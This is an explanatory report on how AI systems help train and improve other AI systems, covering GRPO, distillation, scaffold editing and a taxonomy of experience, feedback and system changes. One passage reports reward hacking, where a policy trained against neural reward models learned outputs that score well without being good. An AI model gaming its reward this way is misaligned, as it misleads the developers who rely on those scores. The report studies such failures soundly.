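# How AI systems improve other AI systems: learning experience, evaluation feedback and system changes

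## How AI systems are trained and improved

AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI systems. A language model may write the examples that another model learns from, grade that model's answers, or edit the instructions and code that it runs on. Sometimes the improved model is a later version of the one that did the work. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of these jobs. What each job involves depends on which parts of a language model system can change and what makes them change.

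### Weights and scaffold

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time.

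On its own, such a network only continues text. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is everything around the network that lets it carry out tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code that assembles the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools and runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until it finishes the task.

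Researchers define the scaffold slightly differently. *SIA* (2026) includes only the fixed parts, such as the instructions at the top of every prompt and the code that routes tool calls and extracts a final answer. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, also include memory, which the agent may rewrite as it works. The broader definition is better suited to discussing improvement, because notes kept from one task change how the system handles the next.

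Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. The pair determines the agent's policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the situation so far. The text of the current conversation also affects what the agent does, but Ren and colleagues leave it out of the pair because it normally disappears when the task ends.

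### Changing the weights by imitation

The simplest way to change weights is to show the network a question together with a good answer and make that answer more probable. Training does this by lowering a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36, and the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the product, is about 1.02. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the directions that lower it. If the three probabilities rise to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.51. It would reach zero only if the network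 gave every token a probability of 1.

Developers first apply this to vast amounts of ordinary text, which is called pretraining, and later to selected questions and answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In both cases the network learns whatever the text contains, so what it learns depends on who wrote and selected the examples. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Training therefore makes a wrong answer in the training set more probable, just as it does a right one, and it doesn't directly reward a correct answer in different words.

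### Changing the weights by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, without example answers to imitate. The policy attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including its actions and result, and the reward is its score.

Where the task allows it, the score comes from a verifier, a check that does not depend on a model's judgment. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training a model to reason, describes the two standard kinds. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and a compiler and test cases check whether code works. Neither check grades the reasoning that leads to the result. According to *PaperGym* (2026), reinforcement learning with such rewards has become the dominant way to train models for reasoning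 after pretraining.

A raw score of 1 or 0 says little until one knows how hard the task was. The method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization or GRPO, deals with this by sampling several attempts at the same question and comparing them with one another. Each attempt $i$ receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Take four attempts, of which the first is right and the others wrong, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. So the success has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The four numbers add up to zero. (Some versions divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$ when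 they compute the standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does. The same group then gives 1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the step and not its direction.)

Training then raises the log-probability of the successful attempt with a weight of 1.73 and lowers that of each failed attempt with a weight of 0.58. The algorithm clips the effect of any one update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model to keep the policy from changing too abruptly.

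*DeepSeekMath* also shows that GRPO is close to imitation. Both methods move the weights along the gradient of the log-probability of some text, multiplied by a coefficient. In imitation, the coefficient is always 1. In an intermediate method, the model samples its own answers and trains only on the correct ones, so the coefficient is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, the coefficient is the advantage, which can be negative.

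*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) simplifies the formula for right-or-wrong rewards: if a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A lone success among sixteen attempts therefore has an advantage of about 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the model. Training tasks therefore have to be kept near the limit of the model's ability.

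Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a page of work on an approach that fails, training reinforces that page too.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works on problems that a verifier can check. DeepSeek used it alone to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained network, without fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Mroueh (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated rounds of GRPO raise the success rate above its starting level if each round reaches its mathematical optimum. The proof does not explain the size of DeepSeek's gain, and real training runs only approximate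 that condition.

A rise in score is evidence of learning only if the test problems were absent from training, because a model trained on a problem and its answer may just reproduce the answer. Developers therefore run a held-out test, in which they set some tasks aside before they begin and measure the finished system on those. Keeping these tasks out of every later decision is harder than setting them aside, as the next example shows.

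### Changing the scaffold while the weights stay fixed

None of the above changes the scaffold, which can also greatly affect performance. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the other, at about $19,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none.

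Other tasks may not show gaps that large, because these puzzles reward remembering what earlier moves did, which the second scaffold helps with. Still, OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings are again retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

An AI can also change a scaffold. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its own scaffold. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and an evaluation system groups the failures by cause. The same model, with its weights unchanged, then reads a summary of those failures and proposes several small edits. The system tests each edit on two sets of tasks, one that supplied the failure records and one whose records the model never sees. It keeps an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises.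 For example, one model repeatedly created required output files too late, and the edits that were kept pushed it to create them earlier.

On the second set of tasks in Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, MiniMax M2.5 solved 40.5% with its original scaffold and 61.9% with the revised one. GLM-5 rose from 42.9% to 57.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%. Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held-out, and the model never read the records of its attempts at them, but the scores on them helped decide which edits were kept. If someone tried twenty edits that had no effect, on a test where chance moves the score a couple of points either way, some would look like improvements and be kept. The gains are probably too large to be due to chance alone, but chance may account for part of them. Measuring how much would require tasks that weren't used to select the edits.

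### One round of improvement as a single step

All of these procedures fit one description. Ren and colleagues write self-improvement as an update that takes the agent's configurations so far, together with signals that the agent produced by running, and returns the next configuration. If the signals may come from anyone, and if one separates the kinds of input, the step looks like this:

$$(\theta_{t+1}, \Sigma_{t+1}) = U(\theta_t, \Sigma_t;\; E_t, F_t, \Delta_t)$$

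$E_t$ is the experience the system learns from, $F_t$ is feedback on how good an output or action was, and $\Delta_t$ is a direct edit to the system. Any of these three inputs may be empty. $U$ is the procedure that uses these inputs to produce the next version of the system.

In supervised fine-tuning, $E_t$ is a set of questions and answers, and the feedback comes before training, when somebody chooses which answers to include. In reinforcement learning, $E_t$ consists of tasks and rollouts, and $F_t$ consists of rewards; the weights change and the scaffold does not. In *Self-Harness*, the records of failed attempts are the experience, the pass or fail results are the feedback, $\Delta_t$ is the edit, and the weights stay the same ($\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$). An edit can also change $U$ itself, as when DeepSeek replaced an older training algorithm with GRPO, and it then affects every later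 round. Correcting a single answer does not count as a step if it leaves both the weights and the scaffold unchanged.

### Who supplied the ingredients, and why that changed

People used to supply nearly every input used to train and improve AI systems. Writers produced the example answers. For tasks without a verifier, raters compared or scored outputs. Developers then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgments so that it could score many more attempts than the raters could read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers wrote the prompts, tools and control code and designed the training procedure, though laboratories now give models some of that engineering work too.

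Cost is the most obvious reason for the change. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, note that expert annotation is expensive and costs more per example as datasets grow, because the number of experts is limited. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a scaffold that suits one model may suit the next badly, and that new models arrive faster than engineers can tune a scaffold for each.

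At one minute each, a person would have needed about 44 working years to grade the 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. A verifier can grade them with a few lines of code, but only when the answers are checkable. Much of what people want from a language model, such as a good summary or sensible advice, can't be checked this way. A model acting as judge can grade millions of these outputs, too many for a team of human raters.

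The last reason is that people grade some tasks poorly. For the PRM800K dataset, trained annotators graded mathematical solutions step by step. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate, from a discussion on the dataset's issue tracker, that about 20% of these labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that human feedback will stop being informative as models approach human ability in a field. *DeepSeek-R1* makes a similar argument about human examples, saying that a model that only copies human reasoning is limited by the people it copies.

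The last of these three reasons, human error on hard tasks, is a good argument for verifiers, which let DeepSeek-R1-Zero train without human solutions. It is a weaker argument for model judges, because where people cannot grade an answer well, they also have trouble telling whether the judge can. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that, over a long training run, the policy learned to produce outputs that scored well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

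By 2026 DeepSeek had partly reversed this approach. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing a reward model built on extensive human annotation with a judge that grades answers against written criteria. People still supply a small, varied set of annotations. The same network writes and grades the answers, and DeepSeek trains it to do both.

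## What the three roles are, and how to tell them apart

A network that both writes and grades answers, as DeepSeek-V4 does, makes two contributions to its own training. DeepSeek could replace either one with human work, by paying people to grade the network's answers or by having the network grade answers that people wrote. Both would be cases of AI improving AI, but they could go wrong in different ways. It therefore makes sense to classify each contribution separately, where a contribution is something that an AI system supplies for use in an update.

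### What an improver can hand over

The improver is the AI system that makes the contribution, and the target system is the one that changes as a result. They may be the same system. A contribution can enter the update formula introduced earlier at one of three points.

Experience ($E_t$) is material for the target system to learn from, such as worked examples, practice tasks, opponents, environments and records of acting in them. Feedback ($F_t$) is information on how good an output or action was. It can be a score, a preference for one answer over another, a grade for each step, or a written critique. A system change ($\Delta_t$) is a direct edit to the target system's weights or scaffold. An edit to $U$, the procedure that turns experience and feedback into new weights, is also a system change.

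All three roles lead to a changed system, which makes them easy to confuse. In reinforcement learning with a model judge, the judge produces scores, and a training algorithm uses them to change the target system's weights. An AI that rewrites a prompt, by contrast, chooses the change itself. Ren and colleagues make this distinction for agents that improve themselves, which can do so indirectly, by producing signals that a separate update rule uses, or directly, by editing their own prompts, memory, tools or control code.

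Experience and feedback are both indirect, but faults in them need different fixes. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to learn from, however good the judge is, so an easier problem would help. If the judge accepts wrong answers because they sound confident, the judge needs to be improved, since easier problems won't correct its errors.

### The replacement test

When an AI contribution's role isn't obvious, we can imagine replacing it in one update with a contribution that does the same job but comes from a person or a fixed rule, while keeping everything before that update the same. The ingredient of the update that differs usually identifies the role.

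Suppose a model judge scores four attempts at a problem 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives GRPO advantages of 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others. A human grader then replaces the judge and accepts the second attempt as well as the first. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1, −1. The attempts are the same, but training now reinforces the second one instead of suppressing it. Only $F_t$ changed, so the judge supplied feedback. If the AI had instead written the problem, replacing it with a textbook problem would have changed the attempts, so the AI's contribution would have been experience.

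The test's limit to a single update matters because, over a thousand updates, the human grader would produce a different policy, that policy would make different attempts, and eventually every ingredient would differ.

The test identifies the kind of help the AI gave but doesn't measure how useful it was. If the human grader gives the same four scores as the judge, the judge still supplied feedback, even though it only saved the grader time.

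### Hard cases

Many methods collect a model's answers to questions, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. The answers are experience, and the filter is feedback because it judges them, even if the training program never receives a score. The filter in effect sets each answer's training coefficient to 0 or 1. Replacing it with a rule that keeps every answer would change the rejected answers' coefficients from 0 to 1 but leave the answers themselves the same.

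Who supplies that feedback depends on the filter. STaR, an early method of this kind, uses known answers to choose which solutions to keep, so the model supplies only experience. Ren and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues that keeps the answers on which a model's repeated attempts agree. In that method, the model supplies the feedback too. Ren and colleagues warn that this kind of filter can fail when the model is confidently wrong, because its attempts may all give the same wrong answer.

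Distillation is less clear-cut. In its standard form, a student model reads a piece of text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every word $v$ that could come next. Training lowers

$$L = -\sum_v q(v) \log p(v)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's. If the teacher is certain of one word, this reduces to the ordinary imitation loss for that word. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "rises" and 0.3 to "grows", and the student gives them 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.97. It reaches its minimum, about 0.61, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The probabilities amount to a demonstration that includes the alternatives, so they are experience.

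In on-policy distillation, the student generates text first, and the teacher's probabilities then show how good each of the student's word choices was, which makes them feedback. The distinction between feedback and learning experience is not sharp here, though. If the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each point in its own text, those probabilities both grade the word it chose and show which words would have been better. Calling them feedback is partly a convention, used because the teacher scores text the student generated.

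A written critique can take any of the three roles. Suppose a model comments on a proof: "The third line divides by x, which could be zero." If the comment serves to score or revise that proof, it is feedback. If developers train the target system on a thousand such comments so that it learns to write critiques, the comments are examples to imitate, and therefore experience. If someone adds the comment to the target system's permanent instructions as something to check, it is a system change. It is also common for a model to read the comment, repair the proof and then train on the repaired version, in which case the comment is feedback and the repaired proof is experience.

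Reward code is hard to classify because the model writes a program that judges behavior, and writing it could also be called an edit to the training procedure. In Eureka, a language model writes code that scores a simulated robot's movements during training. This code is feedback, because replacing it with an engineer's scoring code would change the scores for the same recorded movements but not the algorithm that learns from them. The model writes the code once, and the code then scores every later movement. Changing how GRPO turns scores into advantages would be a system change, because the algorithm would learn differently from the same scores.

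Other programs can be classified the same way, by what they deliver to the target system. Code that generates practice problems delivers experience. A unit test written by a model runs without any model judging the result, but the model that wrote it still determined what it checks.

Suppose an agent fails to book a flight because the website expects the month before the day, and it saves a note about the date format. The record of the failed booking is experience, and the error message is feedback. The note is a system change because memory is part of the scaffold and the note will appear in later prompts. Replacing it with a different note written by a person would change only $\Delta_t$. In Reflexion, an agent writes reflections on its failures and rereads them on later attempts, so those reflections are also system changes. If a fixed program instead stores the full log of every attempt,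 the AI supplies the experience and the program makes the change.

Finally, an AI may choose which existing tasks the target system practises. This choice counts as experience, because replacing it with a random order would change which tasks the target system attempts. It isn't filtering, even if the AI uses past scores to choose, because a filter judges existing answers and there is no answer yet to judge. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual parts of curriculum learning, which is training in order of difficulty. One measures how hard each example is, the other sets the order, and neither grades an output.

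### Whether mixed methods defeat the distinction

Hardly any real method stays within one role, which is a possible objection to using the roles to sort the literature. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own categories. They write that many practical systems mix generated demonstrations, evaluations and exploration in one cycle, so they sort each method by its dominant signal.

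A role describes a contribution rather than a whole method, so one method can involve several roles. Sorting methods by their dominant signal is simpler but hides differences that matter. For example, Ren and colleagues classify both filtering by agreement and filtering by unit tests as generated demonstrations. The model judges its own answers when filtering by agreement, while a program judges them when filtering by unit tests, so the warning about confident mistakes applies only to filtering by agreement.

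*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAL, in which a model generates training material or instructions for its own update and fine-tunes on the result. The updated model's performance on tasks then serves as a reward for learning to write better updates. The training material is experience, and the instructions are a system change if they alter how the fine-tuning runs. The reward is feedback, but it comes from the tasks rather than the AI.

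A second example is *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a machine-learning engineering model that searches for better programs. Training the model on verified records of its searches improves it, and it then proposes program edits in later searches. The records are experience for the model, while the edits it later proposes are system changes for the models those programs train.

Keeping the roles apart also helps locate a fault. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the better ones. If the test never changes, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn from it, and further gains shrink or stop. Alex Iacob, a PhD student on the team, argues that the test limits how good the agent can become. The source is the university's account of its own researchers' motivation, so it is weak evidence of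 how often this limit matters. But if he is right, the feedback has to change, because better edits alone would not help.

An AI's role depends on which target system we consider. An AI that rewrites a judge's instructions makes a system change to the judge, and it also changes the feedback for the model that the judge grades. Both descriptions are correct, so a classification has to name the target.

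### Self or other, lasting or temporary

The three roles don't distinguish a system that improves itself from one that improves another. A large model that writes examples for a small one and a model that writes examples for its own next version both supply experience. Zhou and colleagues classify this separately, distinguishing updates that the agent produces itself, updates from a "teacher" (a separate updating role that uses the agent's records and feedback), and joint updates. GEPA, which revises a system's instructions after reading records of its work, counts as a teacher update because a separate optimizer writes the revisions. That optimizer could in principle run on the same weights as the system it revises. "Self" may therefore mean the same weights or the same role within a system, and specifying which one is meant makes a claim of self-improvement clearer.

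How long a change lasts is also a separate matter. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes task-local corrections, which affect only the current answer, from persistent changes, which alter weights, prompts, memory, tools or code that later tasks will use. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its draft and rewrites it, which is a task-local correction. The model supplies feedback, but $\theta$ and $\Sigma$ stay the same. If developers then train on the rewritten answers, those answers become experience for a persistent change.

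*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) orders methods by how long their effects last. A refined answer disappears when the episode ends, weight updates made during use last for a session, and scaffold changes accumulate indefinitely. Weight changes can therefore be temporary. Ren and colleagues describe a method that detects questions on which a model is uncertain, has the model generate similar training examples and immediately fine-tunes it on them. If the system then restored its old weights, it would have used training to correct a single answer.

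Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that keeping an update doesn't establish that it helps on later tasks. They also describe two further kinds of change. A structural change alters the improver, and a criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. Among the three roles, a structural change is a system change to the improver. Changing the evaluator is also a system change, and it changes the feedback on everything the evaluator grades.

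### How published schemes divide the field

Most published schemes sort methods by what changes, and some also consider when it changes or who approves it. Ren and colleagues first ask whether a method updates the weights or the scaffold. They then divide weight updates by signal, into demonstrations that the agent generates, evaluations, and experience from acting in an environment. In the three-role scheme, the demonstrations and the records of acting in an environment are both experience, and evaluations are feedback. They divide scaffold updates by component (prompt, memory, tools or the whole scaffold), which specifies more precisely where a system change occurs. A training algorithm is part of neither the weights nor the scaffold, so an AI that redesigns one has no obvious place in these categories.

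Gao and colleagues ask what evolves, when, how and where. "When" separates changes during a task from changes between tasks, and "where" separates general agents from those for a particular field. Their formula comes close to the three roles:

$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$$

The formula takes the agent system $\Pi$, its record of acting $\tau$ and the feedback $r$, and returns a changed system $\Pi'$. Every update yields a $\Pi'$, whoever designed it, so the formula doesn't distinguish an AI that writes a new prompt from an AI whose scores lead some other procedure to a new prompt. That distinction requires $\Delta_t$ as a separate input. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, has similar wording. It defines self-improvement as turning experience and evaluation feedback into persistent updates, so it presents experience, feedback and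 updates as stages of one process rather than as alternative things to supply. It also grades systems on five levels, according to whether people or the system propose, apply and validate changes, whether the system can alter its own improvement mechanism, and how widely the improvement transfers.

Chen, Wang and Qu sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves. They placed 393 under improvement during deployment, 340 under training, 318 under the evaluator and 139 under AI research itself, with the remaining 60 on theory, limits and safety. Their evaluator category overlaps with feedback but isn't the same thing. It covers work that makes judges better, whereas an AI supplies feedback whenever it judges, even if nobody improves the judge. A second axis records whether a person reviews each change, audits the results of an automatic signal, or reviews nothing. The three roles carry no such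 information, and for questions of oversight it may be the more important axis. (The counts are approximate, since keyword rules and a single annotator did the sorting.)

The five roles in *AI4AIR*, a survey by Ao, Lian and colleagues (2026), are annotator, synthesizer, optimizer, evaluator and orchestrator. The survey maps them against stages of AI research such as data engineering and model evaluation. Going by the names, a synthesizer supplies experience and an optimizer makes system changes. An annotator could supply experience if its labels are answers to imitate, or feedback if they are ratings of quality. An evaluator supplies feedback only if its scores affect an update; a final test that changes nothing is measurement. An orchestrator could supply experience by choosing tasks, or change the procedure by rearranging its steps. The roles are jobs in a research process, and one job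 can produce more than one kind of contribution.

The schemes also differ on what belongs in the field. In standard distillation, a large model might write a fixed set of exercises for a smaller one. Gao and colleagues exclude this because the exercises don't depend on anything the smaller model has done. Ren and colleagues' definition also excludes it, because the learning signal must come from the agent's own execution. Under AI4AIR it would be ordinary data work. Both exclusions make sense in a survey of self-improvement, but the large model has still supplied the experience that improved the smaller one.

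According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *A Survey on AI for AI* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of improvement: refining the answer to one task, lasting self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement, which also requires the system to get better at making further improvements. These levels describe how far an improvement reaches, and an AI could supply experience, feedback or a system change at any of them.

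The table below classifies methods by contribution. Its entries for SEAL, GEPA, ReasoningBank, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents follow Zhou and colleagues. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from an agent's past attempts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine edits a coding agent's own program. In Hyperagents, the part that proposes improvements can also be edited. The recipe search comes from *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis in which language models propose training recipes and run experiments to test them.

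| Method | What the AI hands over | Role | Target system | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Worked solutions; known answers filter them | Experience | Itself | Weights |
| Filtering by agreement | Answers, and a vote on which to keep | Experience and feedback | Itself | Weights |
| Standard distillation | Word probabilities to match | Experience | Another model | Weights |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's own words | Feedback | Usually another model | Weights |
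| Eureka | Code that scores movements | Feedback | A robot's control policy | Weights |
| Self-Refine | A critique of a draft | Feedback | Itself, for one answer | Nothing |
| SEAL | Training material or update instructions | Experience or system change | Itself | Weights |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Verified records of program search | Experience | Itself | Weights |
| GEPA | Revised instructions | System change | The system it revises | Prompt |
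| Reflexion | Written reflections on failures | System change | Itself | Memory |
| ReasoningBank | Verdicts on attempts, and strategies drawn from them | Feedback and system change | Itself | Memory |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Edits to agent code | System change | A new version of itself | Code |
| Hyperagents | Edits to the task agent and to the agent that proposes edits | System change | Itself, including the improver | Code |
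| Recipe search | New training recipes | System change | Models trained with the recipe | Training procedure |

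## Training examples written by AI

Worked examples are the most familiar kind of experience an AI can supply. One model writes questions, answers or both, and another model, or a successor of the first, trains to reproduce them. The imitation loss is computed the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text, so developers could use generated examples without a new training method, although getting examples good enough to imitate is hard.

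### Copying a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, developers collect prompts, the teacher (usually a larger or better-trained model) answers them, a filter removes malformed answers, and the student trains on the rest. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) calls this hard-label distillation, because the student trains only on the words the teacher picked. In soft-label distillation, the standard form described earlier, the student matches the teacher's probabilities.

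Soft labels carry more information per word than hard labels, because a sampled answer contains only one of the words that the teacher considered at each point. They also take up more space, because a full soft label has a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The small models that Tang and colleagues study have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Some methods therefore keep only the few most likely tokens at each position. Soft labels also require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who can reach the teacher only through a service that returns text has to use hard labels.

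Distillation still needs prompts, and in 2022 a method named Self-Instruct had the model write those too. It began with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. A program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool and asked for new ones, and the model then wrote inputs and answers for them. A rule discarded instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, and the rest joined the pool. The loop produced about 52,000 instructions, and GPT-3 was then trained on them. No step checked whether the answers were right, so the training data included GPT-3's mistakes. GPT-3 probably learned to follow instructions more than it gained new knowledge.

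### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

When problems have known answers, a program can check the solutions a model writes. STaR, also from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on each problem and keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct. If the model gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The hint is removed before the solution becomes a training example. The original model is then trained on all the kept solutions, and the resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

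ReST-EM, published a year later, removes the hints and samples many solutions per problem. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, the E-step samples outputs from the current model, and the M-step fine-tunes the model on those that earned a positive reward (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*).

Filtering changes which problems the model learns from. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts is

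$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model attempts each problem eight times and its correct solutions become training examples, a problem it solves 20% of the time has a 0.83 chance of yielding at least one example, compared with 0.15 for a problem it solves 2% of the time. With 500 problems of each kind, about 416 of the easier ones and 75 of the harder ones would enter the training set. If every correct solution is kept, the easier problems supply about 800 examples and the harder ones about 80, so 91% of the examples come from easier problems. Keeping at most one solution per problem lowers that share only to 85%. The model would need about 88 attempts at a harder problem to have the same 0.83 chance of solving it at least once.

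STaR's hints are another way to bring hard problems back into the training data, though reasoning written with the answer already known may justify the answer without showing how to find it. Lucky guesses cause a similar problem even without hints. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, and the filter keeps whatever reasoning came with the correct guess.

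Both methods need answers to check against. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude in their survey that self-training works when answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades when they can't.

### Generated data in current models

Developers no longer use Self-Instruct and STaR in their original form, but they still combine techniques from both. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one such combination in unusual detail. DeepSeek took a version of the model that reinforcement learning had already improved, sampled several answers to each prompt, and kept the correct and readable ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions, and fine-tuned the pretrained network on the whole set before another round of reinforcement learning.

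DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to distil six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model of that size, it scored 47.0%. In this comparison, copying a strong teacher worked much better for a smaller model than practising alone, though someone has to train the teacher first.

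By 2026 the generated examples often record an agent's actions as well as its words. In *Frontis-MA1*, for example, the model trains on verified records of its own program searches. Models also help choose human-written training text. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, whose developers had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. Training on the pages the classifier selected raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 12% over training on unfiltered text.

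Another reason for developers to generate text is that human text may run out. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that by 2028 the largest models will train on all publicly available human-written text.

### Rewarding examples for what they teach

Filtering by correctness relies on correct examples being useful. Zweiger and colleagues tested usefulness directly with a method called SEAL. A model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A copy of the model trains on the list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The copy's score measures how useful the self-edit was.

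To teach the model to write better self-edits, Zweiger and colleagues used ReST-EM. The model wrote five self-edits per passage, the system tried each, and the model trained to produce more like the one that helped most. (They also tried GRPO, the group-based algorithm explained earlier, and found it unstable here.)

The SEAL experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7% before any reinforcement learning and to 47.0% after two rounds. Implications from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%, so SEAL's lead there is too small to mean much. The lead was larger when the model trained on 200 passages in one run, with 43.8% for SEAL and 39.4% for GPT-4.1. In that setting, even the implications the model wrote before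 reinforcement learning beat GPT-4.1's, at 41.0%. Perhaps a model learns more easily from text in its own style, but the experiment didn't test that.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, was tested on puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each self-edit was a selection from a menu of training settings and ways to rotate, flip or resize the example puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. Those percentages come from 40 self-edits on eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them under the right settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

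SEAL takes a lot of compute, since every reward requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs questions with known answers for each passage, and the model gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. The model also has less freedom than "self-adapting" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL's self-edits follow a fixed template and can supply only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

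### Agents that build a whole training set

A more ambitious approach asks an agent to work out what a weak model lacks. DataEnvGym, an earlier benchmark, lets data-writing agents see how a student model performs and adapt the student's curriculum over several rounds. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) went further by fixing everything except the data and a few training settings. Four agents each tried to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on six benchmarks. In each round, the agent formed a hypothesis about the target's failures, built a training set, submitted it to a shared training service and received scores and records of the new failures. Each run had about 16 hours and $500 of training budget.

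The final scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Untrained target | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
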